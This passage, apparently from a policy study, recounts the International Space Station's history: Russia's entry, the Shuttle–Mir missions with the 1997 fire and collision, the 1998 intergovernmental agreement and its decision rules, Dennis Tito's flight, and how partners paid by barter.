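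It is hard to tell how much the handling of Russia's entry harmed the partnership, since enthusiasm for human spaceflight was falling in Europe and Canada anyway. Early in 1994 Canada told the United States that it would have to withdraw unless its contribution cost less, and it stayed after negotiators cut the cost by about $550 million. ESA put off deciding what it would build until October 1995. The Office of Technology Assessment had no doubt that the handling of Russia's entry had done political harm. It also reported that the allies seemed convinced they should never again enter an arrangement in which one partner could make the final decisions.

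### A rival on the critical path

At the September briefing, the White House official repeatedly called the Russian contribution "a bonus" to a baseline American station. On that description, the station would not have depended on Russia's hardware, just as it did not depend on the European and Japanese laboratories. But under the November plan, it would need Russia for its early living quarters, lifeboats, fuel and reboosts.

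The change followed from the promise to save money. A partner's contribution saves the leader money only if the leader stops paying for its own version, and the leader then depends on the partner to deliver. Europe's laboratory saved NASA little and so put little at risk. NASA's claim of $2 billion in savings rested partly on taking the tug and the lifeboats out of the American budget. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the United States could not afford to develop its own versions in parallel.

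Alpha would also have depended on Russian hardware, but NASA would have bought it directly from Russian factories. Under the partnership, the Russian state was to pay for several essential parts from its collapsing budget. NASA's payments reduced this risk somewhat, because much of the money went to the companies that were building Russia's part of the station. GAO listed only about $0.1 billion of the $17.4 billion programme as mainly for work that NASA would need to do if Russia dropped out.

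## The Shuttle–Mir missions, 1994–1998

The station planned in November 1993 would depend on Russia, yet Americans and Russians had flown together only once, when an Apollo capsule docked with a Soyuz in 1975. The first of the three phases that Gore and Chernomyrdin had announced gave both sides practice working together. Between February 1994 and June 1998, Russian cosmonauts flew on the American shuttle, shuttles docked with Russia's Mir station nine times, and seven Americans lived on Mir one after another for a total of 975 days.

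NASA paid for the use of Mir. On 23 June 1994 it signed a $400 million contract with the Russian Space Agency, spread over about four years. According to the Stafford Task Force–Utkin Advisory Expert Council Joint Commission's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report* (1999), the contract covered up to ten dockings, up to 21 months of research on Mir, three spacewalks, a docking mechanism for the shuttle and a docking module for Mir. It also covered some work on the new station. By September 1997 the contract's value had grown to $471 million, according to the House Committee on Science's hearing transcript, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Spaceflight, Part I* (1997). NASA paid for the shuttle flights separately.

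### What each stage tried out

| Stage | Date | What it tried out |
|---|---|---|
| A cosmonaut, Sergei Krikalev, flies on the shuttle | February 1994 | Training and working as a mixed crew |
| A shuttle approaches to within 10 metres of Mir | February 1995 | Steering close to Mir, with control centres in Houston and Moscow working together |
| Norman Thagard goes up in a Soyuz and lives on Mir | March–July 1995 | A long American stay, in Russian, under Russian control |
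| First docking | June 1995 | The Russian docking mechanism, and exchanging crews by shuttle |
| A shuttle delivers the docking module | November 1995 | Attaching a new part in orbit, as assembly of the new station would require |
| Six more Americans live on Mir, one after another | March 1996–June 1998 | Continuous operation, supply and joint repairs |

All nine dockings succeeded. Joint working groups, each with a Russian and an American chair, handled matters such as cargo schedules, according to NASA. Daily life on Mir was more difficult. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General's Letter to Congress Concerning the Shuttle-Mir Program* (1997), the first three Americans to live there, Thagard, Shannon Lucid and John Blaha, all said astronauts needed better Russian, and Thagard wanted the new station's procedures to be in English only. Delays to Russia's laboratory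 modules, Spektr and Priroda, also held up research. Thagard had been on Mir for two months before Russia launched Spektr, and Lucid had to wait for experiments travelling on Priroda.

Each side was responsible for certifying the safety of its own vehicles. Roberta Gross, NASA's inspector general, told the House committee that NASA had begun the programme without a rigorous safety analysis of Mir. The Russians kept less documentation than NASA and were reluctant to share proprietary information, and reconstructing the missing records would have taken a lot of time and money. NASA therefore relied on Mir's good record. In December 1994 Gore and Chernomyrdin told the agencies to set up a joint review. Thomas Stafford, the astronaut who had commanded the Apollo side of the 1975 flight, led the American reviewers, and the academician Vladimir Utkin led the Russians. Before each docking, Stafford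 advised NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, on whether the mission was ready.

The missions also gave each government a chance to see whether the other kept its word. In January 1996 Russia wanted to keep using Mir until the end of 1998, and NASA agreed to raise the number of dockings from seven to nine. Marcia Smith of the Congressional Research Service told the committee that Russia had promised in return to deliver two modules for the new station on time and to build a larger cargo ship. By September 1997 Russia had kept only one of these three promises, but NASA still flew both extra missions.

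### The fire

On 23 February 1997 six men were aboard Mir because two crews overlapped. They were supplementing the air supply with canisters of lithium perchlorate, which gives off oxygen when heated. When the flight engineer Aleksandr Lazutkin started one in the Kvant-1 module, it burst into flame. The flame was up to four feet (1.2 metres) long and threw out molten metal, and thick smoke spread through the station. Two Soyuz capsules were docked, each with room for three people, but the fire blocked the way to one of them.

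The commander, Valeri Korzun, found that foam would not stick to the hot canister and switched to water. The American aboard, Jerry Linenger, a doctor, passed Korzun fresh extinguishers and kept tugging at his leg to check that he was still conscious. The canister eventually burned out. According to NASA's *Fire and Controversy*, Linenger examined everyone afterwards and found no serious harm from the smoke.

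Controllers in Moscow did not tell Houston about the fire until it was over. George Brown, by then the senior Democrat on the House committee, pointed out that NASA had first publicly reported a 90-second fire that the crew put out with extinguishers. A later report gave its length as 14 minutes and described the extinguishers as ineffective.

Russian investigators suspected a missing gasket, possibly along with organic contamination, but they could not reproduce the fire on the ground. The Stafford–Utkin Joint Commission considered the fire a random event, because crews had used more than 2,000 canisters of the same design on Soviet and Russian stations. James Oberg, an American engineer who had studied the Russian programme for 25 years, told the House committee that an earlier fire had involved such a canister and that NASA should find the records. The final analysis was still unfinished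 in August 1999.

Mir's main oxygen generator failed on 5 March and the backup produced too much hydrogen, so the crew had little choice but to keep burning the oxygen canisters. Linenger and his crewmates agreed to this but made sure they always had a clear path to the Soyuz.

### The collision

Progress cargo ships normally docked with Mir automatically, using Kurs equipment made in Ukraine. According to NASA's safety case study *Mir-Progress Collision*, Ukraine raised the price after the Soviet Union broke up, and Russia could no longer afford it. To save money, Moscow wanted the crew to steer the ships in by remote control instead.

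During the first attempt, in March 1997, the new commander, Vasily Tsibliev, lost control of a Progress, and it narrowly missed the station, according to NASA's *Collision and Recovery*. The Joint Commission's list of the year's mishaps records only that the ship could not redock. Controllers thought a radar might have interfered with the system, so they decided to leave it off during the next attempt. Tsibliev would then have no instrument to measure the ship's distance or closing speed.

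On 25 June he tried again, watching a television picture from a camera on the Progress. Mir was hard to make out against the clouds below it, and its image grew too slowly for him to judge the speed. Lazutkin and Michael Foale, who had replaced Linenger in May, were looking out of the windows with handheld lasers to measure the distance. By the time Lazutkin saw the Progress, it was too late to stop it. The Progress hit one of Spektr's solar arrays and then Spektr itself, and air began to escape.

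Lazutkin and Foale pulled out the cables running through Spektr's hatch and sealed the hatch with a cover. The pressure was falling towards 600 millibars, and the crew needed 540 to stay conscious. Mir lost about 35 percent of its power, and about half of NASA's equipment was sealed inside Spektr. With the station spinning and its computer down, Foale estimated the rate of spin by holding his thumb against the stars. Controllers in Moscow used the estimate to fire Mir's engines and stop the spin.

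After meeting the Russian engineers in September, the Joint Commission concluded that the collision had no single cause, although early reports had tended to blame one person or organisation. The planners had prepared the test badly, and some of the main operational organisations had taken no part in the safety review. Tsibliev had not practised in a simulator for more than four months, and the simulator had not shown him the moving Earth in the background. The crew were tired after a long mission and out of radio contact with Moscow at impact. The approach was also faster than usual, and the ship had only enough fuel for one try. Stafford thought Tsibliev had made one slightly wrong input at the end, but mainly blamed the way the test had been set up.

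NASA had not reviewed the test, although an American was aboard. On 11 August Frank Culbertson, the astronaut who managed the programme for NASA, wrote to his Russian counterpart, Valery Ryumin, that American safety rules would not normally allow such a test. He asked that NASA help review and approve major activities on Mir. Gross welcomed the request but noted that it came more than two years after the first American moved in. On 22 August the Russians changed the cosmonaut assignments for a spacewalk inside Spektr without consulting NASA, even though the change affected Foale's safety.

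### Whether to send David Wolf

David Wolf was due to replace Foale at the end of September. Gross set out the risks in a letter to Congress on 29 August, but said she had no definitive answers yet. Russia had restricted NASA's access to technical information, and Thagard had been asked not to pass on the electrical diagrams he received. The Russians trained the Americans to ride in the Soyuz but not to fly it. Cosmonauts earned an extra $1,000 for a manual docking, which could encourage them to take risks.

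She also reported doubts about how NASA made its decisions. The agency weighed the effect on relations with Russia as well as the danger to astronauts, and some current and former employees thought this had weakened its assessments. Some feared for their careers if they spoke frankly. She named only one critic, Charles Harlan, a former head of safety at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, who had written to NASA's safety chief four days after the collision. NASA Watch (1997), a website that follows the agency, published his letter.

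Gross described four options without recommending one: carrying on as planned, keeping Mir supplied without leaving astronauts there, withdrawing the astronauts until conditions improved, or ending the programme. NASA had already spent 80 percent of the money, so cost gave little reason to choose any of them.

In April the House had passed a bill that would have barred NASA from leaving another astronaut on Mir until the agency's head certified to Congress that Mir was safe enough. The bill did not bind NASA because the Senate had not acted on it, as AIP's *Sensenbrenner Speaks Out on Mir Space Station Collision* explains. James Sensenbrenner, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House committee and had sponsored the provision with Brown, held his hearing on 18 September, a week before the launch. He compared NASA's tolerance of repeated failures on Mir to its tolerance of damaged shuttle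 seals before the 1986 Challenger disaster. Tim Roemer, whose amendment had nearly ended the US space station in 1993, had asked Goldin in June not to send anyone else to Mir.

Oberg argued that Mir's troubles came from the collapse of Russian funding and would therefore continue. He pointed out that a review in May had declared Mir safe for Foale, six weeks before the collision, and he wanted NASA to wait for a new independent panel. Smith thought NASA had already achieved most of its aims and asked whether the remaining ones justified the risk of two more long stays. Brown disagreed with much of this. He called the programme "enormously successful" and said members of Congress should not try to be NASA's safety engineers.

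Culbertson defended the flight. His deputy said Mir had suffered 111 hardware failures in 1996 and 42 by July 1997, so the rate was not rising sharply. NASA expected 170 a year in the American part of the new station alone. Both agencies had agreed on minimum life support and supplies for an American to stay, and Mir met those conditions. Ryumin had told NASA the same at a review on 12 September (*Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR*, 1997).

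Goldin approved the flight on 25 September, the day of the launch. He said at a briefing (NASA, 1997) that Culbertson's team, NASA's safety office and Stafford's group had all cleared it. He had also asked Thomas Young, an engineer from outside the agency, to examine the inspector general's criticisms. Young's group found that NASA already knew about the problems she raised and was handling them properly.

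Stafford said the risk was no greater than on earlier missions, and that launch and landing were still the most dangerous parts. Mir had recovered much of its power and had almost five ways of providing oxygen. Young said only uncontrolled fire and rapid loss of air could kill the crew, while failures such as coolant leaks were uncomfortable but manageable. He said the fire and the collision were "not aging events", because a new canister had caught fire and a cargo ship had crashed during an experiment. The Russians had agreed not to repeat the experiment without both sides' approval.

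This was a reasonable answer to the claim that Mir was wearing out, but a weaker answer to Oberg. The Russians had tried remote docking because they could no longer afford Kurs, so the collision was connected to Mir's decline even if no part had failed from age. Stafford's comparison with earlier missions was also less reassuring than it sounded, because NASA had accepted the original level of risk without a full analysis.

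The agreement to review tests jointly was a stronger argument for sending Wolf. The May review had covered Mir's condition and repairs, and the reviewers could not have caught a dangerous test that nobody had shown them. The agreement closed that gap and the minimum conditions were met, so the decision to send Wolf was defensible. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) reported that Sensenbrenner still opposed it on the day of the launch.

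Wolf and his successor, Andrew Thomas, came home safely. Mir was more stable during their stays, although in February 1998 burning valve seals filled it with smoke and carbon monoxide, and some of the crew felt sick. The last shuttle left Mir in June 1998 with Thomas and Ryumin aboard.

### A rehearsal or a test

Culbertson compared the missions to Gemini, the American flights of the 1960s that prepared astronauts for Apollo. He called the Mir missions rehearsals for the more expensive station to come, and they worked as rehearsals. American and Russian controllers learned to steer a shuttle and a station with a combined mass of more than 200 tons. Astronauts practised spacewalks in Russian suits and learned to keep an ageing station running. The shuttle carried more than 15 tons of supplies to Mir, saving Russia nine cargo flights. After the collision, Russian controllers gave Foale a much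 larger role in running the station, and he later made a spacewalk to look for the damage.

Even Oberg agreed that Mir had taught NASA a great deal that it would need. The critics complained that the last missions added too little to justify the danger. John Pike, of the Federation of American Scientists, told The Independent that Mir had "got nothing to do with science any more". Some researchers whose experiments had flown were also disappointed with the results, though NASA said it had completed most of the planned work by the end of May 1997.

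The missions were much less useful as a test of whether Russia should be a partner. Russia had accepted the invitation in December 1993, two months before Krikalev flew. The plan then was to begin assembling the station in December 1997, months after the last of the seven dockings first planned, which left almost no time to act on a bad result. Under the June 1994 contract, NASA was already paying Russia for station work. In 1996 it used extra missions to Mir to obtain Russian promises about the station, so the missions had become part of the deal they might have helped to evaluate. The partners signed the station agreement on 29 January 1998, more than four months before the last American left Mir.

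NASA had criteria for ending an individual astronaut's stay, but there was no agreed result that would have kept Russia out of the station. Such a condition would also have been hard to reconcile with the aim of helping to keep the Russian space programme going, which *Collision in Space*, an analysis of the accident, lists among NASA's aims. If Russia had performed badly because it was short of money, cutting off the payments would have made the problem worse.

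By 1997 the dependence also made it harder to end the trial early. Oberg told the House committee that Ryumin had said two days before that an American withdrawal from Mir could lead to a Russian withdrawal from the new station, which Oberg called an implied threat. Smith thought NASA could stop leaving astronauts on Mir with little damage as long as the shuttle kept bringing supplies, since Russia needed the cargo most and had broken some of its promises. NASA had already withdrawn from Bion, a Russian satellite programme, that year after a monkey died. But it kept leaving astronauts on Mir, so nobody knows whether Russia would have withdrawn from the new station in response.

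A trial can keep out an unsuitable partner only while the host can still go ahead without it, and the same would be true of phased access to an AI project. The United States could no longer go ahead without Russia, because it could not afford its own versions of Russia's essential parts. The missions did give early evidence that, although Russian crews and engineers recovered from one emergency after another, their government was late with modules, short of money for docking equipment and behind on its promises for the station. NASA could use that evidence to prepare for delays, but it came too late to help decide whether to depend on Russia.

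## The 1998 agreements and the managing role of the United States

The station agreement of 29 January 1998 has 28 articles and an annex listing the hardware each partner supplies. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reprints it in full. The signatories did not create an international organisation to own or run the station. Gantt notes in a 2002 legal paper, *Status of Multilateral Space Agreements in International and United States Law*, that the agreement also lacks the financing arrangements of a commercial joint venture, such as a way to call on the members for more capital. Each partner builds, pays for and looks after its own part, and the agreement gives the United States the task of making the parts work together.

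### Three layers of documents

As in 1988, the intergovernmental agreement leaves most of the working detail to memoranda of understanding (MOUs). NASA signed separate MOUs with the Canadian Space Agency, ESA, the Russian Space Agency and the government of Japan. The agencies use implementing arrangements to settle particular matters, such as how NASA and the Russian agency compensate each other for services. These arrangements are subject to the MOUs, which are subject to the intergovernmental agreement.

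NASA is a party to all four MOUs, and the other agencies have none with each other. Article 4 prevents NASA from using this position to trade away one partner's rights in a deal with another, because nobody can change a clause that records an agency's rights or duties without that agency's written consent. For instance, the Russian MOU lists Europe's share of the station's power, and NASA and Russia cannot change that figure unless ESA agrees.

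The agreement is a treaty under international law. In American law it is an executive agreement, which a president can make under authority Congress has already given. The 1988 agreement took the same route, partly because of doubts that two thirds of the Senate would approve it in time. The legal status of the MOUs is less certain, since most are between agencies, not states. Gantt reports that NASA considers them binding under international law. Covert adds in *Commitment and Compliance in the Evolution of the ISS Program* (2002) that some governments, including members of the Commonwealth, have not always agreed that an MOU binds them.

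The agreement could take effect only after Japan, Russia and the United States had ratified it. Japan and the United States did so in November 1998, the month assembly began. Russia followed on 27 March 2001, and the agreement entered into force that day for those three and Canada, according to the Dutch treaty register's page on the *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States*. Europe took longer because ESA waited for its three largest contributors to ratify, and France did not do so until November 2004. The agreement took effect for Europe on 28 June 2005. The register lists no British ratification.

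Zarya, Zvezda and the first resident crew therefore all reached orbit under an interim arrangement, which the governments had signed on the same day as the agreement. In it, they agreed to follow the agreement's terms as far as their own laws allowed. Any of them could leave the arrangement on 120 days' notice, about a third of the notice the agreement requires.

### What the United States leads

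Article 1 of the Intergovernmental Agreement places the work "under the lead role of the United States for overall management and coordination". Under Article 7, NASA manages the overall programme, makes sure that everyone's hardware fits and works together, sets the overall safety requirements, and plans and coordinates the station's operation. The other partners manage their own programmes, write detailed safety rules for their own elements and support NASA in its wider tasks. If a design question concerns only one partner's element and the agreed programme documents do not cover it, that partner decides alone. In the joint management bodies, consensus "shall be the goal", and the memoranda of understanding set out how decisions are made when the partners cannot reach it.

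American consent matters most when a partner wants to enlarge the station. Under Article 14, a partner that wants to add something beyond the hardware in the annex must notify all the others. It must always reach an agreement with the United States, but it needs another partner's agreement only if the addition would affect that partner's elements or spacecraft. The stated purpose is to keep the addition consistent with the overall programme. An addition cannot reduce a partner's existing rights without that partner's agreement, and the other partners have no automatic right to share in it.

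### What each partner kept

Each partner owns the elements it supplies, registers them much as a country registers a ship, and keeps jurisdiction and control over them. Jurisdiction over the crew follows nationality, so a Japanese astronaut working in Destiny, the US laboratory, remains under Japanese jurisdiction. An invention made there counts as made in the United States for patent purposes, whoever made it. The MOUs list Zarya among NASA's elements, but the Russian agency launched it, operates it and supplies its spare parts.

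Article 2(2)(b) of the agreement preserves the partners' rights to explore and use space outside the station, alone or with other countries. A partner can therefore build a second station or work with a country that the others would not admit to the partnership. The United States could not use the agreement to restrict Russia's other space activities. It had obtained Russia's promise on missile technology in a separate memorandum in 1993.

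Joining the station does not entitle a partner to the others' technology. Under Article 19, the agencies transfer the data and goods that both sides consider necessary, but no government has to transfer anything against its own laws. A supplier can mark export-controlled data so that the recipient may use it only for station work. The agencies transfer classified material only if both sides agree. Data needed to connect the modules or keep the crew safe normally passes without such restrictions, although a supplier can still mark detailed design and manufacturing data. The aim is roughly to let a partner learn how another's module connects to its own without learning how to build one. These protections continue after a partner leaves.

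### Promises that depend on budgets

Article 15(2) keeps the 1988 rule that a partner's financial obligations depend on the money its legislature provides. The partners promise their "best efforts" to obtain that money, which Gantt thinks requires more than ordinary good faith. Gantt argues that the duty applies to the United States when the president sends a budget to Congress, and that the United States is excused if Congress then refuses the money. France declared on signing that its share of the common running costs could not exceed what its national budget procedure allowed. Article 15 also encourages the partners to use barter to settle what they owe each other.

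The United States soon relied on this freedom. In the MOUs, NASA had agreed to supply living quarters for four people and a rescue vehicle that could bring four home, which would allow a crew of seven. In February 2001, the White House budget office introduced a smaller goal called "core complete", which left both out. NASA later withdrew from the rescue vehicle, although Germany's space agency had been developing heat-resistant parts for the vehicle's test craft. Covert argues that best efforts would have required the president to ask Congress for the money, which had not happened. If Gantt is right about when the duty to use best efforts applies, there was a plausible argument that the United States had breached it.

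The loss fell mainly on Europe, Japan and Canada, which were to share four of the seven crew places with NASA. With only three people aboard, NASA and Russia each had half the places, and any later adjustment for the others had to keep those two shares equal. In November 2001, the European governments wrote to the State Department about the American changes. According to Covert, they were concerned that the United States might already be making design changes that a partner must announce to the others at the earliest opportunity.

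Congress had told NASA to seek cuts in the station use of any partner that wilfully broke its commitments. Covert points out that NASA faced no equivalent penalty. Under the MOUs, the partners will meet if one of them fails in its operating duties, and could reduce its share. But to do this to NASA, they would have to agree to penalise the partner that supplied most of the power and all the shuttle flights.

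### Leaving the partnership

Under Article 28, any partner government can withdraw by giving a year's written notice. The partners must then try to agree terms for its departure, "with a view toward ensuring the continuation of the overall program". The withdrawal takes effect even if they fail. A partner that leaves remains bound by the rules on protecting data and by a mutual waiver of claims for damage.

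If Canada withdraws, Article 28(3) also requires it to make sure that the United States can use and operate the Canadian elements, by handing over any hardware, drawings, software, spares and test equipment the Americans request. The two governments must quickly negotiate a withdrawal agreement, and the United States must pay adequate compensation for any elements that Canada transfers.

Russia, Europe and Japan have no such duty. The article justifies Canada's duty by calling its contribution an essential part of the station. But Article 1 calls the American and Russian elements the station's "foundation", so the same reasoning would apply even more strongly to Russia. The text does not explain the difference, but bargaining power probably accounts for much of it, since the United States could not afford to replace the essential Russian hardware. Canada's arm was designed to ride on an American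 transporter along an American truss, and had little use anywhere else.

NASA could take over a robotic arm if it had the manuals and spares, but even a Russian promise to hand over Zvezda would have been of little practical use without Progress ships and Moscow's controllers. If Russia had withdrawn, NASA would still have owned Zarya but would have had no right to Zvezda.

### Who decides without consensus

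The table sets out the rules in the two most comparable documents, NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Russian Space Agency and its *Memorandum of Understanding* with the European Space Agency.

| Matter | Where the partners discuss it | If they cannot agree | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and assembly | A control board that NASA chairs | The chair decides | A partner can appeal to a committee that it chairs jointly with NASA, and need not apply the ruling to its own elements in the meantime |
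| Operation and use | The Multilateral Coordination Board, which NASA chairs | The chair decides once time runs out | A partner can ask for consultations, and need not apply the decision to its own elements in the meantime |
| Operation and use, where the issue is mainly political | The same board | Nobody; only consultations remain | |
| Choosing and training crews | A crew panel with a rotating chair | The panel decides only by consensus | |
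| An emergency in orbit with no agreed procedure | Urgent consultations | NASA decides | NASA must follow procedures agreed in advance |

ESA's MOU places almost exactly the same limits on the chair, and ESA had won some of them in 1988, so they were not special concessions to Russia. The Russian MOU differs by giving two examples of a political issue: use of a laboratory by an outside country, and whether a proposed use is peaceful. NASA's chair therefore could not rule on either of these against Russian objections. Neither MOU specifies who decides whether an issue is political, so a partner facing an unwelcome ruling has an incentive to argue that it is.

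Consultations begin with officials and then go to the heads of the agencies. After that, Article 23 allows any partner to ask for talks between governments. No court or arbitrator has automatic jurisdiction, so if those talks also fail, the partners concerned may submit the issue to conciliation, mediation or arbitration only in a form they have agreed.

A dispute does not normally suspend a decision. The other partners can carry it out during consultations, and the partner that objects can keep its own elements out of it. This works well enough when the decision does not need those elements. But if the chair ordered Zvezda's engines to raise the orbit and Russia objected, the engines would stay off even though the order still stood. NASA has clearer authority in an emergency, but it would still need Moscow's controllers to send the commands.

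### Russia's better terms

Russia's advantage over Europe lay mainly in its share of the station.

| | Russia | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its own laboratories | 100 percent | 51 percent; NASA has 46.7 and Canada 2.3 |
| Power | All that it produces | 8.3 percent of what is left from the American supply after upkeep |
| Crew places, with three aboard | Half, the same as NASA | None at first |
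| Crew places, with seven aboard | Three | 8.3 percent of the other four, or about a third of a place |
| Ground control | Moscow runs the Russian elements and shares in commanding the whole station | Europe runs its own elements |

Europe's power share had been 12.8 percent in 1988. Japan kept its 12.8 percent, and Canada's share fell from 3 to 2.3 percent. The gap with Russia arose because Europe still covered part of its power and upkeep by giving up room in its laboratory, while Russia brought its own power, living quarters and transport and so had less to cover.

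The two agencies also had equal standing on some joint bodies. During assembly, they co-chaired the medical policy board and a panel on crew matters that concerned only them. Russia certifies the safety of its own segment, and NASA certifies the safety of the whole station. This overlap later became important in the dispute over cracks in Zvezda. NASA did get its way on language, an issue from the Mir years. English became the main language for crew operations, though crews may use others when appropriate.

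The European and Russian MOUs also describe NASA's role slightly differently. During design and development, NASA provides "coordination and direction" in the European text and "management and coordination" in the Russian one. This difference may mean little, because in the clause about the centre that plans research aboard the station, the Russian text refers to NASA's "direction" and the European text uses the softer phrase.

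### Dennis Tito

In early 2001, Russia decided to fly a paying visitor to the station. Dennis Tito, a 60-year-old American who had made a fortune in investment management, had once planned spacecraft trajectories at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. According to SpaceNews, Tito first had a contract to visit Mir, which Russia brought down that March. He would instead pay $20 million for a seat on a Soyuz flight to the International Space Station at the end of April. The flight was needed anyway because the Soyuz that served as the crew's lifeboat was due for replacement. Two cosmonauts would deliver a new one, stay about a week and leave in the old one, with Tito in the third seat.

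In February Ralph Hall, a Texas Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, objecting to tourist visits while the station was still being built (House Science Committee Democrats' *Hall Objects to Tourists During Space Station Assembly* (2001)). NASA asked Russia to delay Tito's flight by several months, and in mid-March Russia refused (SpaceDaily's *Russia Says Tito Will Fly* (2001)). The cosmonauts then boycotted training in Houston in support of Tito, until Moscow ordered them back. By then Europe, Canada and Japan had joined NASA in telling Russia they opposed the trip (SpaceDaily's *End of Mir Gives Way To ISS Impasse* (2001)).

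The four partners objected that Tito had not completed the training in the draft crew guidelines, that the flight fell during a very busy period aboard the station, and that nobody had dealt properly with the legal and administrative questions. On 20 April Russia formally asked the Multilateral Coordination Board for an exemption. The board's chair, NASA's Michael Hawes, referred the request to the crew panel. The board met on 23 and 24 April and granted the exemption unanimously. The decision paper is attached to ESA's *International Space Station partners grant flight exemption for Dennis Tito* (2001). The Soyuz took off on 28 April.

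Tito and the Russian agency accepted conditions on liability, safety training and access to the rest of the station. A resident crew member had to escort Tito in the two American modules, Unity and Destiny. *NASA loses bid to stop joyride flight of Dennis Tito* (Brown, 2001) reports that NASA postponed testing the station's new robotic arm and any major maintenance until the visitors had gone, and charged neither Russia nor Tito for the disruption. The partners also agreed not to propose another amateur until they had adopted rules for choosing and training such visitors.

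NASA had formal grounds for refusing Tito's flight. The crew panel works by consensus, so any one of the four partners could have withheld approval. But the panel was still working from draft criteria, and Russia had a right under Article 12 to reach the station in its own spacecraft. The rule that all partners must approve an outsider's use of a laboratory did not clearly apply, because it covers countries outside the partnership and their companies, and Tito was American. If the chair had ruled against the flight, Russia could have asked for consultations and claimed its right not to apply the ruling to its own elements. That right probably does not extend to doing something the board has forbidden, but settling the question would have taken much longer than the few days left before launch.

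NASA's practical position was worse. The station needed the new Soyuz as a lifeboat, so refusing it would have put the resident crew at risk. Tito would travel in a Russian ship, dock at the Russian end and spend most of the visit in modules that Russian cosmonauts operated. NASA restricted what it controlled, which was the American modules and its own work schedule.

ESA's announcement presented the outcome as proof that the partnership's procedures "have been tested and worked well". Brown wrote that NASA was "faced with no options", which is closer to the truth about the flight itself. Four of the five partners had opposed it for months, and the flight still launched within days of the date Russia had announced. The procedures had some effect on Russia, which asked for an exemption, accepted limits on its passenger and helped to write rules for later visitors. Yuri Koptev, head of the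 Russian agency, said on 11 May that no more tourists would fly until Russia and the United States had agreed on those rules (SpaceDaily (2001)).

### Command or coordination

NASA's managing role was mostly coordination. It controlled its own hardware and the common standards every module had to meet, and it could veto additions. It also had authority in emergencies, though it needed Russian help to use it on the Russian segment. Otherwise, NASA ran the meetings and the schedule, and its chair could break a deadlock but could not make a partner carry out the decision.

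The same rule gave NASA different amounts of power over different partners, depending on what each could withhold. Europe could refuse to apply a decision to its laboratory, but the laboratory would need American power and a shuttle launch to be useful. Russia had more leverage because it could refuse to apply a decision to Zvezda or Soyuz, and the whole station needed both. The United States also had this kind of leverage. In the clearest case from these years, it dropped the rescue vehicle without a board vote or any use of its powers as chair, and the allies lost most of the crew time they had expected.

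## Payment by barter, and where cash was used instead

A partner's right to use the station and its bargaining power both come from the hardware it supplies. The partners have no joint budget. Under Article 15 of the 1998 agreement, each pays for its own part and a portion of the common running costs, and all of them try to avoid paying one another. Under the text, which the Government of Canada reprints, a partner can instead carry out some of the common work itself or barter, which NASA's memorandum with ESA defines as providing goods or services.

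By the end of the 1960s, NASA had a rule that partners in its foreign projects would not exchange funds, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's International Partnerships* (2016). Europe later built the Spacelab laboratory for the shuttle under a barter deal, which European officials remembered as a bad one.

### From hardware to rights

Article 9 distinguishes user elements, such as laboratories and external mounting sites for research, from infrastructure elements, which keep the station running by supplying things like power and robotic services. A partner that supplies a laboratory keeps the use of it, except for a fixed share that goes to the partners whose infrastructure supports it. In return, it gets a fixed percentage of the power and crew time. It can barter or sell any of its laboratory use, power or crew time on whatever terms the other side accepts.

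Europe and Japan therefore each gave up 49 percent of its own laboratory. Canada receives part of that share in return for its robotics. NASA receives the rest in return for supplying power and other services, managing the programme, and making everyone's hardware fit together.

| Partner | Share of power and crew time in the US segment, after upkeep | Share of laboratory room |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.6 percent | 97.7 percent of its own; 46.7 percent of Columbus and Kibō |
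| Japan | 12.8 percent | 51 percent of Kibō |
| Europe | 8.3 percent | 51 percent of Columbus |
| Canada | 2.3 percent | The equivalent of 2.3 percent of all three partners' laboratories |

This table leaves out Russia because Russia keeps everything its own segment produces. Russia also covers the common costs of supporting that segment, under NASA's memorandum with the Russian agency. When one segment needs something from the other, such as power or a cargo delivery, NASA and the Russian agency settle the exchange between themselves.

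The percentages reflect what the partners negotiated for their hardware rather than what they spent on it. The inspector general estimated that Europe and Japan had each spent about $5 billion on construction, yet Japan's share is one and a half times Europe's. The memoranda also bar the partners from charging each other for development costs, so a partner whose module goes over budget gets nothing extra.

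### Europe's yearly bill

The common costs are those of running the station as a whole, including the control centres, joint planning, and launching crews and their supplies. Partners pay for their own experiments separately. The United States, Japan, Europe and Canada divide the common costs of their segment in the same percentages as power and crew time, so Europe owes 8.3 percent. Europe's share became due only once Columbus was working in orbit, in 2008.

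In January 2013 SpaceNews reported that Europe's bill was about 150 million euros a year. That implies common costs of around 1.8 billion euros a year, of which NASA would pay nearly 1.4 billion, Japan 230 million and Canada about 40 million. Europe's smaller share therefore had the benefit of lowering its bill. With the 12.8 percent it had held under the 1988 agreement, it would have owed as much as Japan.

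ESA paid with cargo flights. Its Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), an uncrewed ship launched on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, brought fuel, food and water and used its engines to raise the station's orbit. ESA's *International Space Station gets a boost from Europe* refers to nine planned missions, but five flew. SpaceNews reported that these flights covered what Europe owed until 2017. If Europe's bill stayed near 150 million euros a year, each flight earned it a credit of roughly 270 million euros.

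ESA decided not to build a sixth ATV, so the two agencies had to find something else that NASA wanted and Europe could make. They chose the service module for Orion, the capsule NASA was developing to take astronauts beyond Earth orbit. The module sits under the capsule and provides propulsion, electrical power and storage for supplies. European engineers could adapt ATV hardware to build it. Europe would pay for its use of the station with hardware that would never go there. The memoranda allow this, as long as NASA agrees and consults the other partners.

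ESA put the cost of its work on the Orion service module at 455 million euros and tied it to what it would owe for 2017 to 2020, although four years at 150 million a year would come to 600 million. SpaceNews wrote that the module completed Europe's obligation through 2020, but *Orion European Service Module Development Status and NASA/ESA cooperation* (Dettmann, 2017), an ESA conference paper, described it as a partial offset.

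The deal also made NASA more dependent on Europe. NASA had kept the European laboratory off the station's critical path, but Orion could not fly without a service module. The agreement "puts ESA on the critical path, and we don't do that lightly", said William Gerstenmaier, who ran human spaceflight at NASA. NASA had good reason to be careful, because European governments had approved only 250 million of the 455 million euros and would not decide on the rest until 2014.

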